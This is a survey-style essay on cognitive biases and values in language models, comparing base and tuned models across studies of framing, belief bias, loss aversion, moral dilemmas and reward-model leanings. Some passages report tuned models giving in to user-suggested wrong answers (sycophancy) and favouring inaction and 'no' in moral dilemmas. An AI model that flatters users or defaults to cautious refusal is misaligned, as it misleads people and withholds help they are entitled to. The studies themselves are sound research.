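The published averages count a program that answers at random as a 21st model, so the averages for the 20 language models alone are about 5% further from zero. Scores also vary widely between models. On in-group bias (favouring one's own group), GPT-4o scored 0.00 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.85.

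The random program averages 0.00 because its shifts in the two directions cancel out. But Malberg and colleagues ignore the direction of each shift when they compare how biased the models are overall. On that measure, the random program scores 0.54, while the models score between 0.30 and 0.40. A model that answered at random would therefore rank as the most biased, so only scores that keep the direction can show that a model's biases resemble people's.

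Malberg and colleagues tested only models and took the human direction from earlier research, so their scores can't show how closely models resemble people. A framing score of 0.41 might be higher or lower than people would get on the same tests. The reversed scores at the bottom of the table are easier to interpret. Models tended to favour change where people tend to resist it, which a model that simply copied people's typical choices would not do.

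### Beliefs and preferences across model generations

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) studied how biases change as models improve. They tested twelve models, three from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families (a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one). They asked each model 16 psychology questions, 100 times each, and classified the answers as rational, human-like or other, where "human-like" means the most common irrational answer among people.

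On the ten questions about beliefs, such as estimates of probability, newer and larger models made fewer human-like mistakes. The older Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did so on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five. All four large models avoided the conjunction fallacy every time, whereas GPT-3 had committed it on the Linda problem about two years earlier.

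The other six questions concerned preferences, and on these the trend reversed. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. In one question, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In another, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The final amounts are the same, but most people take the sure thing in the first case and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made both of these choices every time. Llama 3 70B took the sure thing in both cases.

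Some of these preferences may not be errors. All four large models always preferred known odds to unknown ones, as most people do. This violates the standard economic theory of rational choice, but a sensible person might still dislike not knowing the odds. People also tend to gamble on a tiny chance of a large gain and pay to avoid a tiny chance of a large loss, but none of the four models ever showed this pattern. On the questions that tested for it, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave answers that were neither rational nor typical of people.

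Most of the 16 questions come from well-known papers, so the contamination worry applies here too. A newer model may get the Linda problem right because its training data contains more explanations of it. Bini and colleagues also set forecasting tasks, which are closer to real financial decisions, and generated the numbers themselves so that the answers couldn't be in the training data. In each series, a value depends partly on the one before it. People overestimate how strong this dependence is, and so did the three smaller models tested. The three larger models were close to correct when forecasting one step ahead but overestimated the dependence when forecasting five steps ahead. Explaining more about how the series worked made the larger models' forecasts more biased, though the same explanation hadn't affected people's forecasts.

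Advice on avoiding human errors could also make a model's answers less rational. When Bini and colleagues told a model to think like a rational investor, its answers became slightly more rational. For three questions about gambles, they then added a summary of typical human mistakes and told the model to avoid them. The share of rational answers fell by about 29%, and the share of human-like answers rose by about 20%. This fits Yechiam and Tarabeih's warning that descriptions of human biases may lead models to reproduce them.

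The two surveys sometimes give different results for the same model. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored almost zero for loss aversion in the tests by Malberg and colleagues but gave the loss-averse answer 88% of the time in those by Bini and colleagues. It showed clear anchoring in the first set of tests and none in the second. A single test of a bias may therefore measure the model's reaction to that test more than a stable disposition. Neither survey covers models released after 2024, so the much more capable models of late 2026 may have different biases.

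### Which errors count as evidence of copying

We can sort the results by whether people, models or both make the error:

| Who makes the error | Examples |
|---|---|
| People and models | Accepting bad arguments for believable conclusions; repeating popular myths; reacting to how a choice is framed |
| Mainly people | The conjunction fallacy, compared with large models from 2023 and 2024; choosing the two cards that the rule mentions |
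| Mainly models | Choosing cards that the rule doesn't apply to; giving a probability for a black taxi; forecasting worse after an explanation |

An error can be evidence of copying only if people and models share it, and most of the shared errors discussed here are weak evidence. Base models show belief bias on new problems, so neither post-training nor memorised answers can fully explain it. But people and models could have arrived at the same shortcut independently. Framing effects could have a similar explanation, and most of the evidence for them comes from post-trained models.

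Popular myths are much better evidence of copying from human text, because they are so arbitrary. GPT-2 and the GPT-Neo/J models, which are base models, repeated such myths. However, these myths are false beliefs rather than habits of reasoning.

When models don't make a common human error, this is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that models copy everything people do. People often write about the Linda problem to explain the mistake, so a model that copied this text perfectly could answer correctly. The same may be true of the card task, even with new rules, because a model can learn the method from explanations that use the old rules. A fairer test would use a mistake that people make often but rarely write about.

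Errors that only models make can't have come from copying people's typical mistakes. Models must therefore go wrong in other ways, and some of these could produce a human-like answer by coincidence. GPT-3's answer that the ball cost 10 cents looked like a human shortcut, but the model gave the same answer to the nonsensical version of the question, which suggests that it may not have been working out a price at all.

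## Whether the errors come from pretraining or from later training

A human-like error in a chatbot may come from either pretraining or post-training. Two studies led by Itay Itzhak investigated which stage is responsible. The earlier one found that models become more biased when developers train them to follow instructions. The later one concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining. Both findings can be right because the studies measured different things.

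### Three biases before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is usually the first step of post-training. Developers train a base model on many requests, each paired with a good answer. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after this step on three known human biases.

One was the certainty effect. Offered $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, people tend to take the $3,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When the chances are 25% and 20% instead, they tend to go for the $4,000. Another was the decoy effect, in which a phone becomes more popular when a shop also offers a phone that is clearly worse than it. The third was belief bias. For each bias, the researchers wrote questions with and without the feature that sways people, and calculated

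score = (share choosing the target answer with the feature) − (share choosing it without)

If a model takes the $3,000 in 70% of cases when the money is certain and in 40% when it is a gamble, the model scores 0.30. Zero means no bias, and a negative score means a shift away from the human pattern.

For belief bias, the target is the correct answer. The researchers compared arguments about real things, where belief favours the correct answer, with arguments about invented things such as "zint" and "thade". These were the scores for the certainty effect and belief bias:

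| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

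The tuned models scored higher throughout. The decoy results were harder to interpret because the base GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, and Flan-T5 nearly always chose the more expensive product even without a decoy, which left little room for a decoy to increase that choice.

GPT-3's tendency to choose the last option also makes the low scores hard to interpret. A model that ignores a question's content or answers at random will score about zero on most biases. Instruction tuning may therefore have raised the scores partly by getting the models to answer the questions at all. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy on the arguments rose together with belief bias, as one would expect if a model has to engage with an argument before belief can distort its judgement. Lampinen and colleagues found belief bias in the base models they tested, Chinchilla and PaLM 2, so this bias at least does not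 always depend on post-training.

The researchers also collected answers from tuned and base models differently. They took the tuned models' written answers, but for base models they compared the probabilities of the possible answers and corrected for answers that are likely in any context. Applying the correction to tuned models made little difference in a small check, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. A more serious weakness is that the belief scores also rise if a model reasons better about lizards and reptiles than about zint and thade.

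### Swapping the instruction data

When two chatbots have different biases, the cause could be their base models or their later training. To separate these causes, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two base models whose instruction data was public and finetuned each model on both datasets. OLMo-7B is normally finetuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5-11B on Flan, which covers over 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

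They did this three times for each combination, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the new weights. They then scored the resulting twelve models on 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. Here are four of the biases, averaged over the three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
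|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Hindsight bias | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect, hindsight bias and belief bias depended on the base model and hardly at all on the instruction data. Loss aversion depended on the instruction data instead, since both models showed it after training on Tulu-2 and neither did after training on Flan. Many other biases had no clear pattern, partly because scores varied so much with the random seed. Across three seeds, OLMo's status-quo scores after training on Tulu-2 were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27.

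To weigh up all 32 biases together, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. They then asked whether models with the same base model lay closer together than models with the same instruction data. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which for a single model is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance from that model to the others in its group, and b is the average distance to the models in the other group. A grouping's score is the average of its models' scores. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, around 0 when they overlap, and negative when models tend to be closer to the other group than to their own.

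Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.104. Grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. The researchers shuffled the labels 100 times to test whether chance could explain these scores. The result was statistically significant at the 5% level for base model but not for instruction data. A more detailed comparison used a separate score for each of 200 scenarios per bias. It gave silhouette scores of 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data, both statistically significant.

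The base model mattered more than the instruction data, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low. The average distance was 1.183 between models with the same base and 1.327 between models with different bases, a difference of only 11%. For instruction data, the difference was about 4%. Variation between seeds pushes all the models apart, including those in the same group, so the score can be low even when the effect is real. Still, a score this low means that a model's base tells you fairly little about its overall pattern of biases. On the project's website, Itzhak and colleagues write that pretraining "overwhelmingly determines" this pattern, which is a stronger claim than these distances support.

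The amount of later training may also matter. To save computing power, the researchers used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Their Flan-trained versions of T5 scored 0.10 on belief bias for valid arguments, while Google's Flan-T5 scored 0.50.

### What the base model contributes

Even if the grouping were much stronger, it wouldn't show that the biases come from human text, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text. OLMo predicts the next token, like GPT models, while T5 was trained to fill in missing stretches of text and has a separate component for processing the input. Song and colleagues' survey lists network design as one source of bias, and the swap can't separate its effect from that of the text.

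A second comparison used six models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are the same size and have very similar designs. Other researchers had already trained all of the models' weights on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, compared with 0.014 when grouping them by instruction data. This makes it less likely that the original result came only from the difference in design or from a training method that didn't adjust all the weights.

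But six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect division by base model would happen by chance one time in ten. The comparison also can't show which aspect of pretraining matters. Itzhak and colleagues say the ideal experiment would be to pretrain the same model on different texts and then give both versions the same instruction data, but they considered it too expensive.

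The direction of the biases is a bigger problem for the idea that models inherit them from people. The researchers compared the base and tuned versions of both models on the certainty effect and the two belief scores:

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (base) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OLMo after its usual tuning | −0.13 | −0.32 | 0.53 |
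| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Tuned OLMo went in the opposite direction from humans on two of the three. Its belief scores may reflect only a tendency to call more arguments invalid when they are about real things. That tendency would lower accuracy on valid arguments and raise it on invalid ones, which matches OLMo's scores.

In the swap, all six OLMo models had negative belief scores on valid arguments, and all six T5 models had positive ones. This is among the clearest effects of the base model in the experiment, yet OLMo's negative scores are the opposite of what people show. A base model can evidently give its chatbots a stable tendency that it didn't copy from people. Some other stable tendencies, such as OLMo's strong framing effect, are in the same direction as people's.

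The base models' own scores were close to zero, and only T5's score of 0.09 for the certainty effect was statistically significant. This isn't good evidence that they were unbiased, because the tests were multiple-choice and the models could barely answer questions in that format. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, base OLMo got 28.6% and base T5 got 23.0%, when guessing would give 25%.

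These scores also show how the findings of the two Itzhak studies can both be true. Two base models could both score 0 on some bias, then end up at −0.3 and 0.3 after instruction tuning, whichever instruction data they get. The bias would appear only after instruction tuning, as the 2023 study found, but its direction would depend entirely on the base model, as the 2025 study concluded.

### Moral biases in a chatbot but not its base model

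A study of moral dilemmas found that language models show omission bias, the human tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing. The models' bias seems to come from post-training. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 for it.

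The preprint *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024) compared the models with three groups of people. The groups had 285, 474 and 491 members, and the first was representative of the US population. The dilemmas included whether to blow the whistle on wrongdoing and, for the third group, everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum.

The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

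Most of the models also had a bias towards answering "no". Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are in an important meeting. Someone who answers "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" should answer "yes" to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?", but models often answered "no" to both. On the Reddit dilemmas, the gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

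In the last part of the study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot had both biases and the base model had neither. The third version, Centaur, was trained further on data from psychology experiments instead of as a chatbot, and it also had neither bias. This suggests that the biases come from training a model to be a chatbot, not from further training in general. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, blames the attempt to match what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

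A researcher who tested only the chatbot could easily have concluded that Llama had absorbed omission bias from human text. But the result comes from a single family of models. A base model that answered the dilemmas more or less at random would also show neither bias, so the interpretation depends on how well base Llama understood the task.

Perhaps the people who rate chatbots' answers reward caution, and models learn to recommend inaction and say "no" as a result. Later work suggests that this explanation is incomplete. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models lean towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied the wording of the question, the order of the options and their labels separately in 1.35 million trials with ten models.

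With its reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a total bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the option printed last accounted for −0.21. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, he found no clear preference for approving or disapproving, so the bias looks more like a habit of favouring certain words and positions than like moral caution. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased on ordinary yes-or-no questions, but with neutral labels it leaned towards approval by 0.42. Different chatbots therefore seem to make different errors, which would be surprising if they had all copied one human habit.

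### Latent bias and how to test for it

Itzhak and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing latent bias, the patterns of behaviour a model acquires in pretraining, from observed bias, which is how those patterns show up in its answers. On this view, base OLMo already had the tendencies that its tuned versions later showed, and instruction tuning only made them visible. The researchers assume that random seeds affect observed bias but not latent bias, though the swap measured only observed bias.

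The idea of latent bias is risky because it could explain any result. If a bias appears after instruction tuning, it can be called latent. If it doesn't, either the model never had it or the tuning failed to bring it out. For latent bias to be more than a label, researchers must be able to detect it before tuning.

Researchers could first test for a latent bias by changing the prompt but not the weights. In the 2023 study, the researchers put a few sample questions before the real one, such as whether the model would prefer a white or a black shirt. This raised base Mistral's score for the certainty effect from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's 0.29. A question about shirts doesn't hint that sure things are better than gambles, so the samples probably brought out a tendency that base Mistral already had. This is the best evidence for a latent bias in either study, but the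 other base models' scores stayed low.

A tendency that belongs to the model should also survive a change of wording. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) examined the favourite answers of Olmo-3-7B, a successor to OLMo, at each stage of its training. When asked to choose a random popular butterfly, the instruction-tuned version said "Monarch" every time, and it still chose Monarch in 93% of everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. It chose 42 as a random number 73% of the time, but only 13% in scenarios such as picking a raffle ticket.

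Vo and colleagues call a favourite "deep" if it survives such changes and "shallow" if it doesn't. They measured how many of 4,442 questions produced each kind:

| Stage of training | Deep favourites | Shallow favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the deep favourites seem to come from pretraining, and most of the shallow ones from later training. The base model had the same top answer 62.3% of the time for the tuned model's deepest favourites, compared with 20.7% for the shallowest. These favourites are preferences, such as a fondness for Monarch butterflies, but the same method would work for reasoning errors such as anchoring or framing. The difference between deep and shallow might also explain part of the disagreement about where biases come from, since a test with a single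 wording mixes both kinds.

Researchers can also look for a tendency inside the network, in case it affects the internal activity without changing the answers. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, using misleading cues such as a user who says "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". They counted how often a cue made a model switch from a correct answer to the wrong one that the cue suggested. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B switched about 5,950 times and the base version 11 times. In three of the other four model families, the base model switched less than 4% as often as the tuned one. These are raw counts, so a base model that knew fewer of the answers had fewer chances to switch.

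The researchers then gave the base models the same prompts and checked whether their internal activity could predict which prompts would mislead the tuned version. Differences in question difficulty could explain some of the predictive success, so they repeated the test without the cues. In the four families where base models rarely gave in, the cues improved the prediction by only 0.01 to 0.09, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. In tuned models, the corresponding signal was 0.20 to 0.31 above guessing. The signal in base models was clearest when the user openly suggested an answer. If it reflects a latent bias, that bias is weak, and post-training produces most of the tendency to follow the cues.

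The exception was Qwen 2.5, whose base version gave in more often than its tuned version. Its developers had used earlier Qwen chatbots to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible reason but couldn't test it. If they are right, a base model can pick up a chatbot's bias from its pretraining text, so a bias present before post-training didn't necessarily come from people.

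A stricter test would predict biases in advance. Researchers could measure a base model's tendencies with sample questions and varied wording, write down which way each bias should go, and then tune the model on several unrelated datasets. If latent bias is real, the predictions should hold across all the datasets. The existing scores can't provide this test. On valid arguments, base OLMo leaned very slightly in the human direction and base T5 very slightly against it. Tuning reversed both leanings, but neither base score was distinguishable from zero.

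### Whether the errors last

Post-training can also remove errors. According to *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that intuitive biases found in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. This seems to contradict the finding that instruction tuning makes models more biased, but the effect probably depends on the bias. In the 2023 study by Itzhak and colleagues, GPT-4 had a weaker certainty effect than text-davinci-003 (0.20 against 0.43), but a stronger decoy effect when the decoy favoured the more expensive product (0.38 against 0.00).

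Many newer models reason at length before they answer. Psychologists often attribute biases such as anchoring to fast, intuitive thinking that slower thought can correct, so more reasoning might reduce these biases in models too. Kraishan tested this on seven models from four companies, using 30 scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. He asked the reasoning models to use at most 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of reasoning and recorded how many they used.

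The limits on reasoning tokens did not control the length of reasoning well. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620 tokens, GPT-5.1 used about 117 whenever it reasoned at all, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often did not keep to the limit. Within these ranges, more reasoning did not reliably make any model less biased. Reasoning models were slightly more biased than comparable models without reasoning, by 0.031 on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The results are weak evidence about the effect of much longer reasoning.

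More surprisingly, only anchoring ran in the human direction, with an average score of 0.16. Framing averaged −0.34, although the models that Malberg and colleagues tested in 2024 had averaged 0.41 on scenarios from the same benchmark. Loss aversion, escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing plan) and confirmation bias were also negative in all seven models, but each was tested on only five scenarios, so the choice of scenarios could explain these results.

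Kraishan suggests that developers may have trained models so heavily towards answers people prefer that some biases reversed. That would fit the finding by Shapira and colleagues that post-training pulls models away from how people behave in some games. But he also scored the answers differently from Malberg and colleagues, and an oddity in the five scenarios or their scoring would affect all seven models alike. *OMIT the Action* (2026) still found omission bias in all eight models it tested, though the size of the bias varied widely and asking a model to consider moral principles before answering could reduce it.

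If the framing effect really has reversed, either newer base models no longer have it or post-training now overrides it. Kraishan tested no base models, so his results can't show which. He did test DeepSeek's V3, and DeepSeek has released the base version of that model, so researchers could run the same scenarios on it. They would need to add sample questions to the prompt, since base Mistral's preference for sure things barely showed without them.

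## Whether human values are found in base models

A base model that struggles to answer multiple-choice questions about logic will struggle as much with ones about values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 questions from US opinion surveys. They picked questions on which the most common answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, fell on opposite sides of the scale, and recorded the option number to which each model assigned the highest probability. On every set of questions, all three models chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Llama and OLMo chose it for all 200 questions that divided the parties. The researchers concluded that these answers couldn't be interpreted as value preferences and left them out of their analysis.

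A model's tendency to choose the first option can look like a political opinion. Suppose a hypothetical survey lists the Democrats' usual answer first on 60 questions and the Republicans' first on the other 40. A model that always chooses the first option will match the Democrats 60% of the time, but it might match the Republicans more often if the researchers reversed the options. Any study that gives survey questions to base models has to rule out this effect.

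### What to measure instead

One solution is to ask each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and to use the probabilities instead of the top answer. Suppose a question has two options. Being listed first adds b to an answer's log-odds, being listed second subtracts b, and the model's leaning towards the answer's content adds c. The log-odds are then c + b in one order and c − b in the other, and their average is c. If b is 3 and c is 0.4, the answer gets a probability of 97% when it comes first and 7% when it comes second. The model's top choice is the first option in both orders, but the average shows a slight leaning towards this answer, equivalent to a probability of 60%. The correction works only if the effects of position and content add together in this way.

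The end of the prompt matters too. Shapira and colleagues ended theirs with the opening of a data record, so that the natural next word was a decision such as "accept" or "reject". Base models then gave the possible decisions a combined probability of about 90%. With an unstructured ending, that fell below 10%, which would have been too little to show reliably which decision a model favored.

Researchers can also look for values without asking the model questions, either by examining the network's internal activity or by training the base model further and seeing which leanings survive. Liu and colleagues did something like the second when they trained base Llama on about 2,500 survey answers, varying the share that matched the Democrats' usual answer from none to all. Depending on the mix, the trained models sided with the Democrats on 0% to 99% of the questions where they matched either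 party. If base Llama had political opinions, a small amount of training could overwrite them.

The models' answers to questions outside the training data are better evidence of the leanings they had before this training. Liu and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. Averaged over all the mixes and training methods, the three models' answers aligned with the first group in each pair between 43% and 57% of the time. The mixes were symmetrical, so a strong leaning in a base model would probably have pulled these averages further from 50%. This indirect evidence suggests that any leanings on these questions were weak.

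### Moral directions inside the network

In 2022, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues popularised looking for morality inside a language model. They studied BERT, an early model that learned by filling in missing words, and compared its internal representations of phrases about actions. They found a "moral direction" in these representations that roughly separated actions people approve of from those they condemn. The researchers could use this direction to rate new phrases, although nobody had trained BERT to give such ratings, and to make generated text less toxic. BERT represented people's moral judgements, but the researchers put the ratings to use.

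A single direction for right and wrong can't show whether a model distinguishes cruelty from disloyalty. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these finer distinctions using moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on several partly separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A rival theory holds that all moral judgements are based on harm. The researchers examined seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights, along with their instruction-tuned versions.

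For each concern, they collected about 200 short scenarios in which somebody violates it. They also wrote scenarios about breaches of mere convention, for comparison. They ran these through a model, recorded its internal activity h at the last token, and took a difference of averages:

v(care) = average h for care scenarios − average h for the others

They then took Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern and scored each post by how far the model's internal activity pointed along v when processing it. If a base model distinguishes the concerns as people do, posts labelled "care" should score higher on the care direction than comparison posts.

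They did so for all five concerns in all seven base models, so the distinctions exist before any post-training. Some were faint, though. Yu and colleagues report that the chance of a correctly labelled post outscoring a comparison post was above 55% in every case, where 50% would mean no distinction. The average gap between the two kinds of post ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The researchers measured each gap at whichever layer showed it best, which makes the distinctions look stronger.

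Vocabulary could explain part of the separation. A post about authority is likely to mention bosses, police or parents. A network that tracked only these subjects would separate such posts from others without representing what is wrong with disobedience. So the results are better evidence that base models represent what people moralise about than that they organise morality as people do.

Post-training changed these directions but didn't create them. It made care much easier to detect in Llama 3.1 8B and all five concerns harder to detect in Qwen2.5 7B. It also made some directions more consistent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral posts scored below the comparison posts, the reverse of the expected order, in 33% of layers in the base model and 4% after instruction tuning.

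Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions affect what a model writes by adding them to its internal activity while it filled in a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the model's answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added, and subtracting the direction shifted them the other way. The first-option problem is less serious here because each model is compared with itself, so a constant bias would affect both sets of answers.

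The size of the shift varied by model. The same relative amount of steering changed the answers of tuned Mistral 7B about twenty times as much as those of the base version, so base Mistral represents the concerns, but its questionnaire answers barely depend on them. Tuned Llama 3.1 8B was more than three times as responsive as its base version. In the Qwen models, the base versions were two to four times as responsive as the tuned ones.

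So the base models represent moral concerns, and steering can make them express a concern more strongly. But a person who values loyalty is guided by it without outside intervention. The experiment shows that the models have a mechanism for expressing these concerns, but not whether it guides them without steering.

### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

A leaning would look more like a value if it survived training towards something else. Reward models offer a way to check for this. Developers train these models to score answers by how much people would prefer them, then use the scores to train chatbots. But a reward model usually starts as a language model, so it may keep some of the language model's leanings.

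*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

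To test this more widely, the researchers used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists sort into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower.

The difference was moderate. Of the ten highest-scoring answers, an average of five were communion words and none were agency words for Gemma, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama. Llama-based models still favoured love and friendship overall, but less strongly than Gemma-based ones.

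A model might give a word a high score simply because it is common, so Christian and colleagues also asked for the worst thing ever. A model that values freedom should rank it lower as an answer to this question. The differences between the families reversed for words about agency and communion, but for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity they went in the same direction for both questions. The differences in this second group look more like a tendency to favour certain words than like values.

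The researchers then traced the main difference to the underlying language models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns as answers. The pretrained versions showed the same difference as the reward models, including its reversal when the question was about the worst thing, so the difference existed before instruction tuning or training on human preferences.

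They also found a way to treat the difference between two language models as a reward. When developers train a model π₁ to earn a reward r without straying too far from where it started, the ideal result is

π₂(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and β sets how much the reward counts. This can be turned around. For any two models, the logarithm of π₂/π₁ shows which answers a reward would have to favour to turn the first model into the second. Very rare tokens can produce huge ratios that make no practical difference, so Christian and colleagues weighted each one by how likely the two models were to use it:

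score = ½(π₁ + π₂) × (log π₂ − log π₁)

They worked this out for the instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama. Of more than 85,000 tokens, such a reward would favour "Freedom" most and, apart from a formatting symbol, discourage "Love" most. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size. If the gap came from small models' poor grasp of language, it would more likely have shrunk.

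The base model enters the formula for π₂ as the starting point, π₁, and again through r if the reward model was built on a similar base. Training a chatbot on human preferences may then fail to correct a leaning that the reward model shares with the base model.

More preference data can reduce the leaning and could in principle remove it. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the tuned Llama and Gemma, using identical settings and between 13,000 and 106,000 human preferences. In a run with about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. Roughly 100,000 preferences were needed to reduce it substantially. Even after that many preferences, reward models built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did, still differed from both of the others. A Llama and Gemma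 pair from another group differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences, although that group used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

This persistence is the best evidence so far that something like a leaning in values can begin in pretraining and outlast later training. The reward models started from tuned models, so the training runs alone can't show that the leaning came from the base models. The evidence for that comes from the pretrained versions' probabilities, which show that the base models express the leaning.

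The reward models offer slightly stronger evidence of values, because their leaning affects which answers earn a reward. But this doesn't establish whether a chatbot would behave differently when it has to choose between somebody's freedom and somebody's friendships, because the researchers tested mostly one-word answers with nothing at stake.

It is also unclear where the leaning came from. Love and freedom are both human values, and Llama and Gemma both learned from large amounts of human text. They could differ because their developers chose different text, or because the models were designed or trained differently. Without knowing how people would rank the same words, we can't tell which family's ranking is closer to a human one.

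### A survey of 106 models

A comparison of many models might separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 106 models, 83 of them open, 242 questions from the World Values Survey. They embedded each question in 625 imagined situations that varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy. They converted the answers into scores on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, tradition and benevolence, and compared them with the scores of about 95,000 people.

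To find out what shapes a model's usual score on each value, they set up a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ log(size) + β₂(stage) + β₃(family) + error

Size is the number of weights, and stage is 0 for a base model and 1 for a tuned one. β₂ estimates how much tuning changes the score among models of the same size and family. A large family effect with a small stage effect would suggest that differences in the score come from pretraining. This evidence would not be conclusive, because tuned models from one family also share their developer's post-training methods.

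The researchers placed models and people on a two-dimensional map of values and reported how far 24 Llama and Qwen models were from the human average before and after tuning. Tuning brought 11 models closer and took 13 further away, so a single number for its effect could mislead. Qwen3 4B went from 6.4 units away to 0.9, while Llama 3.1 8B went from 1.7 to 7.7. These distances are rough because reducing ten values to two dimensions distorts them, but they don't support the idea that post-training generally makes a model's values either more human or less human.

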